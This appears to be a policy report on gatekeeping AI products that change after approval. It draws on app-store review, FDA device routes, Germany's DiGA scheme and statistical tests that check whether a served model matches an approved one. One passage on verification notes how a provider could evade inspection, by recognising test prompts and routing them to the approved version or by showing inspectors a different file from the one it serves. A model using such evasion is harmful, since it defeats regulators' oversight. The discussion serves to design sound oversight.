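# Approving AI models that keep changing: lessons from app-store review and medical software regulation

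## What release approval is, and why changing AI models are hard to approve

A release gate is a check that a product or update must pass before users can get it. The body that runs the check is the gatekeeper. Apple is the gatekeeper for its App Store, where developers cannot offer an app until Apple has reviewed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is also a gatekeeper. A manufacturer generally has to satisfy the FDA before selling a new pacemaker, or software that looks for tumours in scans. Proposals for an AI regulator often cite one or both as precedents.

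People who install an approved app, and hospitals that buy an authorised device, rely on an inspection they did not carry out. That is reasonable only if the product they get matches the one the reviewer saw. A pacemaker meets this condition fairly easily, because the factory keeps making copies of the design the reviewer examined. Software is harder to approve because its maker can replace it overnight, and both app stores and medical regulators have had to work out rules for updates. AI products are harder still, because a company can change how one behaves without releasing anything it would call a new version, and the product's answers vary even when nobody has changed it.

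### A shop and a regulator

An app store is privately run, and its owner decides which apps to allow. Apple publishes its rules in the *App Review Guidelines*, and according to its *App Review* page, it reviews all apps and all updates, 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours on average. Because Apple reviews every new version, it does not have to decide which updates are big enough to need a review. But a quick review can't cover much, and a day is too short for a clinical trial. The review also applies only to the app that the developer submits. A chatbot app mostly connects users to a model running on a server, and the model's owner can change it there without submitting anything to Apple.

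A medical regulator is a public body with legal powers, and it checks fewer products than an app store does, and more slowly. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the agency examines high- and moderate-risk devices before sale, which is called premarket review, and generally exempts the lowest-risk ones. A law-journal article, *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), puts the total at about 950 devices a quarter over the past decade. The agency judges each device against its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which the manufacturer offers it. For example, a program authorised to help radiologists decide which chest scans to read first is not authorised to tell patients at home what their scans mean.

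The medical system assumes that a device will stay largely unchanged after the FDA evaluates it at one point in time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer that wants to change a device must generally file again, unless the FDA has agreed to the change in advance. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, and apparently none of them used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images on request. After August, the trade publication MedTech Dive still knew of no regulated use of generative AI in a marketed device. The medical precedent therefore comes almost entirely from narrower software, much of it for radiology and cardiology, and nobody yet has a record of how FDA review works for a chatbot.

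### What there is to approve

An AI model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build many different products. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent FDA thinking, points out that these can include medical products for which the developer never designed the model.

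A company that builds on a foundation model can fine-tune it, which changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The company can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question and that users usually do not see. For example, a pharmacy could use one to instruct its assistant never to suggest doses for children. A system prompt can change the model's answers a great deal without changing its weights.

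This makes it unclear what a rule about "AI models" covers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the line between a model and a system ambiguous. It proposes that a model is the trained parameters (the weights) plus the architecture (the layout of the calculations). A system is the model plus everything else needed to use it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Users always deal with a system, so a gatekeeper that approves a model has approved only one component of what they use.

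### How an AI product changes after approval

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes by where they happen: in the model, in the system around it, or in the interface people use to reach it, such as a chatbot. The table below is organized by type of change instead. Its last column gives the usual case, since a company can always choose to announce more.

| Change | Example | Who makes it | What outsiders can see |
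|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | A symptom checker moves from one foundation model to its successor | The developer releases the successor; the company selling the product adopts it, sometimes automatically | The launch of the new model, but often not which products now run on it |
| Further training | A developer trains an existing model some more so that it flatters users less | The model's developer | A new version name or a release note, if the developer issues one |
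| Fine-tuning by a customer | An insurer trains a model on its own past letters to claimants | The customer, often through the developer's service | Usually nothing |
| Edited system prompt | A bank tells its assistant to stop discussing mortgage rates | The company that deploys the model | Usually nothing except different answers |
| New tools or data sources | An assistant that could only draft emails can now send them, or looks things up in a different drug database | The deploying company | A new tool often appears as a feature; a different database rarely does |
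| Altered safety filters | A separate program that screens requests starts letting more chemistry questions through | The developer, the hosting company or the deploying company | A different pattern of refusals, if anyone is counting |
| Routing to another model | A service sends easy-looking questions to a cheaper model | Whoever runs the service | Usually nothing |
| New kind of user | Teenagers take up an assistant that its maker designed for nurses | Users themselves, or a sales department | Advertising, where there is any; only the company has the usage records |

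Often one company holds the approval and another changes the model. Hall Render notes that firms building medical devices on another company's foundation model may know little about how the developer trained it, what its limits are or when it changes. A gatekeeper could therefore question the approved company closely, get honest answers and still learn nothing about a recent update.

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much outsiders can find out about the models of nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Each company sells access to its own models through an API, the connection by which a customer's software sends requests to a model. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names for their models, and seven publish numerical safety results, but only two publish a list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. Seven also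 run a chatbot to which the test applied, and none of them discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety evaluation.

One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, not how often these companies change their products without announcing it, and a company with a poor score might change very little. The finding is still a concern for a gatekeeper, because a promise that users get what the reviewer saw gives less assurance when nobody outside the company can check it. A pinned version, which a developer keeps unchanged under a separate name, helps show that the weights are the same, but does not by itself show that the system prompt and filters are also unchanged.

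A new kind of user differs from the other cases in the table because nobody has altered the product. US law allows for this, up to a point. *Meaning of intended uses*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines intended use by the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling, which may be shown by their claims, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. Intended uses may change once a product is on the market, but a firm does not acquire a new one merely by knowing that doctors use its authorised device for something else. Actual use can therefore move away from what the reviewer had in mind while the approval remains formally valid.

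### A changed product, changed surroundings, or chance

Suppose that in March a reviewer tests a medical assistant, and it tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance. In June it tells someone with chest pain to lie down and rest. Someone may have changed the product. Or the product may be the same, but its users now describe their symptoms in ways the testers never tried. Or the assistant may always have given the bad answer occasionally, and the reviewer happened not to see it. These explanations are easy to confuse, and a gatekeeper that confuses them will choose the wrong remedy.

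Most of the legal and ethical writing concerns products that a person or an automatic process has changed. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe the "update problem" in medicine, which is how to regulate a system that keeps changing after approval. They contrast locked systems, whose parameters are fixed before clinical use, with adaptive ones, which keep learning from new data. Their own addition is that copies of an adaptive system also become different from each other. If each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's patients, the same scan may eventually get different readings at two hospitals, and a regulator may have to monitor every copy. Fine-tuning by customers has much the same effect on a foundation model, even without continuous learning, because each customer who trains the approved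 model ends up with a different one.

Requiring a product to stay locked, though a natural response, does not stop it from getting worse. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes how models that read medical images lose accuracy as hospitals replace their scanners, patient populations shift and diseases show up differently. An update can usually fix this, but a slow and expensive approval process discourages updates. The paper cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported any update with new data. Some of the other devices may not have needed one, and the figure depends on what manufacturers chose to report, but it suggests that freezing a product is not automatically the cautious choice. Similarly, a language model that learned last year's advice about a drug may keep giving it after doctors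 have abandoned it.

Chance is easier to overlook, because older software mostly gave the same output for the same input. A language model typically builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers within a minute. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave several of Anthropic's Claude models 25 programming tasks, three to five times each, and found that responses to the same task sometimes passed every check in one run and failed in another. They also report that a database function written by one model passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, which they take as a sign that the provider had changed something without announcing it.

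The model may have been altered between Monday and Tuesday, but chance could produce the same pattern. An unaltered model that passes a certain test 90% of the time has a $0.9^5$, or about 59%, chance of passing all five runs on Monday, and about a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs on Tuesday. Both will happen about 24% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that, without more information from the provider, a customer cannot tell new weights from a new safety policy, a change in the serving system or ordinary randomness.

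Measures of change between versions run into the same trouble. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple one:

$$D = \frac{\text{test requests that the old and new versions handle differently}}{\text{all test requests}}$$

$D$ depends only on whether a version answers a request, declines it, passes it to a person or authorises an action. It is good for detecting updates that quietly make a product more permissive. As *RADE* acknowledges, it misses updates that turn right answers into wrong ones, because both versions count as having answered.

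The formula also assumes that a version always responds to a given request the same way. If a version answers a borderline request 90% of the time and declines it otherwise, two runs of that version will differ 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). Testers would need to measure how often two runs of the old version differ before attributing any of the difference to the new one.

The obvious remedy for a changed product is to review it again. A new review does little about changed surroundings unless somebody monitors the product in use and notices the change. When answers vary by chance, repeating the review helps only if the reviewer asks each question many times and judges how often the bad answer comes up. How to combine these measures is unsettled, even at the FDA. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's August 2026 discussion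 paper, proposes no policy and asks for comments on risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Examining a single version closely makes most sense for a product that doesn't change, but watching for harm and taking a product off the market don't depend on that. Anyone designing a release gate for AI has to work out which of its parts still work when the product keeps changing.

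## Deciding what exactly is approved

Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that drafts discharge letters, the summaries patients take home after a stay. The company rents a foundation model from its developer, writes a system prompt, connects the model to each hospital's records and adds a filter that blocks letters containing another patient's details. A gatekeeper approves the assistant. A month later, the company rewords the system prompt. Whether hospitals still have an approved product depends on what the gatekeeper approved, which could be any of the following.

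| Unit of approval | What it fixes | What can still change unseen | Duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of weights | The numbers the model learned in training | The system prompt, tools, filters and users | The developer reports every new set of weights, including fine-tuned ones; somebody else answers for what companies build on them |
| A model with its prompt, tools and filters | The whole configuration that produces the answers | What the tools find when they look things up; who uses the product, and for what | The company logs its settings and reports edits, or at least those above an agreed size |
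| A finished product for one use | The purpose, users, setting and promised performance | Any component, if the company decides the change doesn't matter; what people really do with the product | The company checks each change against the approved use and watches results in practice |
| A training procedure | The data, method and tests for producing new versions | How each new version behaves wherever the tests don't look | The developer keeps training records, tests every version and lets inspectors see the results |
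| A developer | Who may release products, and by what internal process | Anything about the products themselves | The developer accepts audits, reports incidents and can lose its status |

The file of weights is the easiest of these to identify and probably the worst to approve on its own. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which changes the file but may barely change the answers. A one-line edit to the system prompt could alter every discharge letter without changing the file. A gatekeeper that reviewed a model only when its file changed would review many harmless changes and miss some serious ones.

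If approval covers the whole configuration, an edit to the prompt counts as a change. But a company may reword its prompt every week, and a web search tool returns different pages from one day to the next even if the company changes nothing. The gatekeeper therefore needs a rule about which differences count, or it will receive more filings than it can review.

Approving a training procedure is attractive when new versions come often. But training involves chance, so a developer that runs the same procedure twice on the same data will normally get somewhat different models. The approval therefore covers a range of possible models, and most of the assurance has to come from the tests each one must pass.

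Approving the developer is the loosest option, and Apple already does a little of it. Apple's guidelines allow drug dosage calculators only from drug manufacturers, hospitals, universities, insurers, pharmacies and similar bodies, unless the FDA or a foreign counterpart has approved the calculator. Apple says it wants to be sure somebody will support and update the app over the long term. This is a sensible requirement, but a good hospital can still release a bad update, so certifying developers seems more useful as an addition to product review than as a replacement.

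### Apple's answer: the app file

For most apps, Apple approves the file that the developer submits, and its rules are meant to stop the app from changing significantly afterwards. Guideline 2.5.2 requires an app to be self-contained in its bundle, the package of files that a user installs. The app may not download, install or run code that adds or changes features in itself or other apps. Apps that teach programming get a narrow exception if users can see and edit all the source code. The purpose is clearer in a parallel rule for Mac apps, which may not download anything that would "significantly change the app from what we see during the review process".

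Apple's licence agreement with developers is looser than the guideline. It lets an app download interpreted code, which can run without first being built into the app, if the code does not change the app's primary purpose by adding features inconsistent with what the developer advertised. A downloaded script that adds a feature consistent with that purpose would seem to satisfy the licence but breach the guideline. Apple has apparently never had to choose between judging changes by whether they add features and by whether they alter the app's purpose. A gatekeeper for AI would have to choose, because a new model version nearly always changes what a product can do but rarely its purpose.

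Guideline 4.7 covers software that is not in the app's file. It permits mini apps and mini games written in web languages, streaming games, plug-ins and chatbots, and makes the developer of the host app responsible for all of them. If any of this software breaks the guidelines, Apple rejects the app. The developer must filter objectionable material, respond to reports, block abusive users and restrict access by age. The developer also needs the user's consent each time the app shares data with a piece of outside software, and Apple's permission before giving that software access to the phone's own functions. Finally, the developer must supply an index with links to all the outside software the app offers. An index works well for mini games, but it can't list what a chatbot might say.

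For chatbots, Apple has largely given up on approving a fixed product and settled for having somebody to hold responsible. Apple reviews only what developers submit. Developers must keep their servers running during the review, so a reviewer can try the live model, but only as it is that day. If the developer replaces the model the following week, the phone receives different text but no new code, so Guideline 2.5.2, which restricts downloaded code, does not obviously apply. Because the app file has not changed, the developer has nothing to submit.

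Some developers have exploited the period after approval. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026, after a year of complaints about harmful apps in the store. In January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had identified dozens of apps that used AI to undress people in photographs. Apple explained the revision on its developer news page, alongside *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. A new guideline, 2.5.19, covers apps that misrepresent themselves during review and change after approval, for instance by adding features missing from the submitted version. Apple calls this a clarification of its older ban on hidden features. It also says that in the previous year it kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse.

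The new guideline gives Apple clearer grounds for removing an app once it finds out what happened, but doesn't help Apple find out. The guideline also targets deception, which most changes to AI products don't involve. If a developer openly moves its health app to a newer model that turns out to give worse advice about medicines, the developer has not misrepresented anything to the reviewer and may not have added a feature.

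### The 2026 dispute over apps that write software

Guideline 2.5.2 proved hardest to apply to apps whose purpose is to produce new code. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary words and an AI model writes it. Replit, Vibecode and Anything all offered this on the iPhone. The difficulty arose when users wanted to try out their programs, because the phone would then be running, or at least displaying, a program that did not exist when Apple reviewed the app.

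The vibe coding app Anything launched in November 2025 without difficulty. Apple began blocking its updates in December, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Apple last approved an update to Replit in January. The blocks became public in March, when the technology publication The Information reported them. Apple responded that it had no rule against vibe coding and was applying guideline 2.5.2 as it would to anyone.

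Apple asked Replit and Vibecode for different changes. Replit showed each finished program in a web view, a browser window embedded in its own app. It had argued that the generated code ran on a separate virtual machine and the phone only displayed the result, as a social media app displays a page when someone taps a link. Apple's reviewers at first rejected this argument, according to The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates*. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* reports that Apple expected to approve an update that opened the program in a separate browser instead of the web view. Apple asked Vibecode to remove the ability to make software for Apple devices.

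Anything then tried the browser solution, but Apple blocked that update too. Apple removed the app on 26 March. The developers had tried four technical fixes by then, according to their statement in 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*. The app came back on 3 April, and Anything celebrated with a $5,000 programming contest. By the following Monday the app was gone again, according to AppleInsider's *Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store*.

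Apple's reasons became public mostly through Anything's co-founder, Dhruv Amin. AIChief's *How vibe coding app Anything is mounting a comeback*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says Apple feared that the app could download malicious code. Apple also feared someone might build a harmful program, install it on their own phone and claim that it had passed App Review. Shortly before the second removal, Apple reportedly told the company that it could not market itself as an "app maker".

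Replit fared better. iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026) reports that at the end of April its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the claim that Replit's app downloads new code after approval a lie and said he was willing to go to court over it. On 15 May he announced the app's first update in four months. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) notes that neither Apple nor Replit said whether Replit had changed its previews. In the latest reports, Vibecode was still unable to release updates (as of April, according to Gadget Hacks), and Anything was out of the store. Anything was building apps for customers who sent it text messages and was planning a desktop program for previews.

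One blogger, in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026), asked why Apple was blocking the updates if the approved versions already broke a long-standing rule. Critics also raised concerns about competition, because these apps rival Xcode, Apple's own programming tool, and help people make web apps that never pass through the App Store. Apple may well have wanted both to enforce its rule and to limit competition, but neither motive easily explains why Vercel's v0, a similar app, could keep publishing updates throughout.

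Replit had a good case on the narrow technical point, because if the code runs on a remote machine, the app on the phone is still the one Apple approved. Apple's worry was also reasonable, because users were seeing unreviewed software inside an app Apple had approved. A rule about files can't settle this dispute, since the two sides disagreed about whether the generated program was part of the app. Moving the program to a browser makes it easier for users to see that Apple has not checked it, though it doesn't make the program safer.

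Any gatekeeper that approves a fixed AI configuration will face the same problem, because many assistants now write and run small programs while answering questions. The gatekeeper should decide in advance whether those programs count as part of the product, and publish its decision. Apple has not done this. The June revisions described in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) did not change guidelines 2.5.2 and 4.7, and neither appears in Apple's list of the October changes.

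### The medical answer: a product for a purpose

Medical regulators start from a product's intended use, which determines what must be tested. For example, software might flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists read those scans first. The manufacturer can collect X-rays from the right kinds of patients, ask specialists which ones show a collapsed lung, and count how many the software misses and how many false alarms it raises. The reviewer then judges whether those error rates are low enough for a tool that only reorders a queue. The same rates might be far too high for a tool that sent patients home without a radiologist looking at the scan. That second tool would need its own review even if its code were identical.

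An open-ended assistant has no such starting point. People ask it about recipes, tax returns and chest pain, sometimes in the same conversation. Even if a reviewer tests only health questions, the result depends heavily on which ones are included. Imagine an assistant that handles 99% of routine questions correctly and 80% of emergencies. It scores about 98% if emergencies make up 5% of the test, but 89.5% if they make up half. For an ordinary device, the intended use would settle the right mix, or at least narrow the argument, but nobody has stated an intended use for the assistant.

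The US definition of intended use described earlier adds a difficulty, because a firm's knowledge of how people use its product is not enough to establish an intended use. A developer that sells a general-purpose assistant and tells people not to rely on it for medical advice may therefore have no medical use for the FDA to review, even if many users describe their symptoms to it. A small company that sells the same model as "Rash Checker" clearly does have one. The distinction makes some sense, because people are more likely to trust a product that claims medical skill, but it can leave the product with by far the most users without FDA review.

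A gatekeeper could require the developer to choose one use and make the assistant decline all others. This gives the reviewer something definite to test, but it removes much of what people like about a general assistant, and the refusals also need testing. Or the gatekeeper could approve uses one at a time, each with its own tests, and forbid the developer to advertise unapproved ones. A developer might also give the regulator a master file, a confidential file about its foundation model that device makers can cite. Each device would still need its own intended use.

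For the discharge-letter assistant, it is probably best to approve the product for its purpose and record the exact configuration that passed. The purpose determines what the tests should measure. The record lets the gatekeeper notice if the company rewords the prompt, a change that an approval based on purpose alone would leave to the company's judgement.

### Checking that users get the approved version

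A record of the approved configuration is useful only if somebody can compare it with what the company is serving. Public interest in that comparison goes back at least to 2023, when many ChatGPT users complained that it had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind the chatbot. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

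In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) objected that these figures did not show a loss of ability. Every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's usual answer, and the model was bad at the task both times. In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and colleagues had run the marks along with the code. When they later added non-prime numbers to the prime test, the drop was smaller, from 84% to 51%. With the formatting marks removed, the June programs did better than the March ones.

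So the study partly measured format. The change in format would still have mattered to a customer whose software ran GPT-4's code directly, because that product would have stopped working in June. A gatekeeper has to distinguish between finding that a model's behaviour has changed and finding that the model has become worse.

Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI kept both versions available under dated names. Pinned versions like these are the simplest aid to checking, and a gatekeeper can easily require them. But a name is only the company's claim about which model is running, and outsiders could not confirm that claim at any of the companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined.

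When anyone can download the weights, a cryptographic hash gives much stronger evidence. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit of the file changes the string, and for the standard methods nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The gatekeeper publishes the hash of the approved weights, and a hospital compares it with the hash of its own copy. The method works equally well for system prompts and filter settings, which are also files.

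Inspectors can use a hash to check only a file they can access. A company that runs the model on its own servers could show an inspector the approved file and use a different one to answer customers. To detect this, inspectors would need access to the running system, or the company would have to use specialised hardware that signs a record of what it has loaded. A hash also doesn't show how much a file has changed, since rounding the weights and retraining the whole model both produce a different hash.

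The remaining possibility is to judge by the answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. The tester puts the same prompts many times to a trusted reference copy and to the service in question, then asks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. Their preferred test uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. For reference answers $x, x'$ and service answers $y, y'$, all drawn independently, it is

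$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

where $E$ means the average and $k$ scores how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions at which their text matches. If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets are on average as similar as two from the same set, and the result is zero.

Suppose the reference answers yes to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the service does so 60% of the time. Let $k$ be 1 when two answers agree and 0 when they don't. Two reference answers agree 82% of the time, two service answers agree 52% of the time, and a reference answer agrees with a service answer 58% of the time. The discrepancy is $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$. The test allows for ordinary randomness because it compares whole patterns of answers. With a limited number of answers, the estimate will rarely be exactly zero even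 when the service matches the reference, so the tester also has to work out how large a value chance alone would produce.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered in known ways, such as by rounding the weights or fine-tuning. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, it detected the typical alteration about 77% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services for four of Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Some of these differences may have been harmless, since the test detects a difference between two services but doesn't show which is better. Even so, a customer who chose one of the 11 because of Meta's published test results was relying on results for a somewhat different product.

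Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no reference copy. A gatekeeper could collect several thousand answers during its review and compare later answers with those. It would have to keep its prompts secret and send them from ordinary-looking accounts, or a company could recognise the test and route it to the approved version. It would also need to plan for false alarms, since a daily test that wrongly flags an unchanged service 5% of the time would do so about 18 times a year.

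Tests are most likely to miss narrow changes. If an update alters the answers to only one prompt in 500, a test with 25 randomly chosen prompts has about a 95% chance of missing all the affected prompts, however many times the tester repeats each one. The gatekeeper can improve its odds by choosing prompts on subjects where a bad answer would do the most harm, but to do that it needs to know what the product is for.

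## Carrying out the first review

Once a gatekeeper has decided what it is approving, someone has to examine it. Apple usually reviews an app within a day, the FDA takes months to review medical software, and the developers of the largest AI models do much of the examining themselves. These reviews also look for different things, and a gatekeeper for AI would need something from each.

### App review, from upload to decision

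The developer uploads the app and fills in a form for the reviewer. Apple asks for notes on any special settings, a working user name and password if users must sign in, and a video or the equipment itself if the app needs unusual hardware. If an app works with medical hardware, the developer must also supply proof of regulatory clearance for every place where the app is available. Apple checks for this proof but doesn't repeat the medical regulator's work.

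Automated tools then scan the file for problems such as known malware and calls to the phone's private functions, which outside developers may not use. Next, a human reviewer signs in to the app, taps through the main features and compares them with the developer's description and screenshots.

Finally, the reviewer either approves the app or rejects it and names the guidelines it breaks. The developer can fix the fault and resubmit, write back to the reviewer, or appeal. Apple will speed up the review of an urgent bug fix. If it finds other faults in a bug-fix update, it may approve the update anyway and let the developer fix them in the next submission, as long as they raise no legal or safety concerns. Any gatekeeper should consider a similar rule, because blocking a bug fix leaves users with the broken version.

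Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them.

| Section of the guidelines | Typical faults | Rejections | Share of all rejected submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Crashes, unfinished apps, misleading descriptions, hidden features | 1,354,418 | 65% |
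| Legal | Privacy, copyright, missing licences | 495,673 | 24% |
| Design | Copycats, spam, apps that do very little | 415,532 | 20% |
| Business | Breaches of the payment rules | 283,820 | 14% |
| Safety | Objectionable content, risk of physical harm | 151,159 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one submission can break several guidelines. Apple also counts submissions rather than apps, so an app that fails three times adds three rejections.

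Most of this work is quality control. Apple says that over 40% of unresolved issues concern guideline 2.1, which covers crashes, placeholder text and missing information. Safety is the smallest category in the table, but Apple does more to protect users than this suggests, because it classes hidden features and downloaded code as performance problems and privacy as a legal one.

Google publishes less about its Play store. In a February 2026 post on its security blog, the company reported that in 2025 it blocked more than 1.75 million apps from publication for breaking its policies, down from 2.36 million the year before, and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Without the total number of submissions, nobody can calculate a rejection rate from these figures or compare them with Apple's. Google warns developers that some reviews take seven days or longer.

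Apple's 24 hours include waiting time, and a reviewer spends far less than that on each app. In 2021, at the trial of a lawsuit by the games company Epic, an Apple executive said the company had about 500 reviewers. If Apple still had that many in 2025, each handled about 18,000 submissions, which works out to about six minutes per submission over 230 eight-hour working days.

In six minutes, a reviewer can find out whether an app opens, matches its description and asks for permission before using the camera, but not whether a health app gives good advice. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 200. A reviewer who tries ten conversations has about a 5% chance of seeing one ($1 - 0.995^{10}$). Apple would approve this chatbot nearly every time, even if the reviewer knew enough medicine to recognise the bad answer. Although a quick review can't provide evidence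 about rare failures, it is still worth doing for every AI product submission because it catches careless and fraudulent developers with little effort.

### The FDA's three routes

A manufacturer that needs the FDA's permission to sell a device generally takes one of three routes, depending on the device's risk and whether a similar device is already on the market.

| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer must show | Usual evidence | FDA's target |
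|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on sale, known as the predicate | "Substantial equivalence" to the predicate | Laboratory and software tests; for AI, often tests on stored patient data | 90 days |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, with no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given rules the FDA sets for that kind of device | Performance tests, often with clinical data | 150 days |
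| Premarket approval | High-risk devices, such as pacemakers | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from evidence about the device itself | Usually clinical trials, plus information about manufacturing | 180 days, or 320 if an outside panel advises |

The FDA's clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions, so the whole process often takes longer than the target. Before the clock starts, the manufacturer spends months or years gathering the evidence.

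In a 510(k) review, the FDA asks whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. It then asks whether any difference in technology raises new kinds of safety questions, and whether tests show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This comparison is efficient when the predicate is good. But the predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and after several such steps a new product can be quite unlike anything that went through a clinical trial.

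Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, and the evidence for them is often thin. Windecker and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) examined the FDA's public records on 903 AI-enabled devices. They found clinical performance studies for 505 of the devices, and only 12 of those studies were randomised trials. According to Medical Device Network, many of these products are tested mainly on past cases or fixed sets of questions, and the FDA says such tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic.

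The FDA may already have cleared one product that uses a language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a product from the company UpDoc received 510(k) clearance in December 2025. This seems to conflict with MedTech Dive's statement, mentioned earlier, that no marketed device used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. The two accounts might differ because the fixed protocol, not the language model, makes the medical decisions. If so, the clearance shows how to fit a chatbot into the existing system by giving it very little to decide, but not how to review one that generates its own advice.

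### Letting a product in while the evidence is gathered

Since 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe apps from an official directory of digital health applications (DiGA, from the German initials), and public health insurers pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices runs the directory and has three months to decide whether to list an app. The app must already be a lawful medical device and meet other requirements, such as those on data protection. Its maker must also show that it benefits patients' health or improves the way they receive care.

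A maker that cannot yet prove its app has a benefit can apply for a provisional listing by submitting early data that make a benefit plausible and a plan for a proper study. It then has a year to carry out the study, and the institute can extend this deadline by up to another year. The listing becomes permanent if the app is shown to have a benefit, and otherwise the app is removed.

Germany's national association of public health insurers counted 68 apps that had entered the directory by the end of 2024. Only 12 had proved a benefit at the start, and the other 56 entered provisionally. Around ten had left by the end of that year, and the rest either had permanent listings or were still collecting evidence. A migraine app called M-sense left in 2022 after its study failed to show the benefit its maker had hoped for. Makers also withdraw apps for commercial reasons.

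The insurers have complained, with some reason, about paying for unproven apps, but an AI gatekeeper could copy two features of provisional listing: the maker must say in advance what it will measure, and the permission expires unless the results are good enough. The scheme fits rapidly changing products less well. If a company replaces the model behind its app halfway through a twelve-month study, the results will mix data from two products, and the one that gets the permanent listing may have been tested for only six months.

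The FDA has begun something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, participating companies can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices is 30 pages long and includes 26 questions. It is not policy or even draft guidance, and the FDA says the paper leaves open whether its ideas would require new legal powers. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance several years later.

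The FDA thinks its usual way of testing software, which relies on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may not work for generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA is therefore considering sorting products by risk, testing them somewhat as medical schools test doctors, and relying more on monitoring after release.

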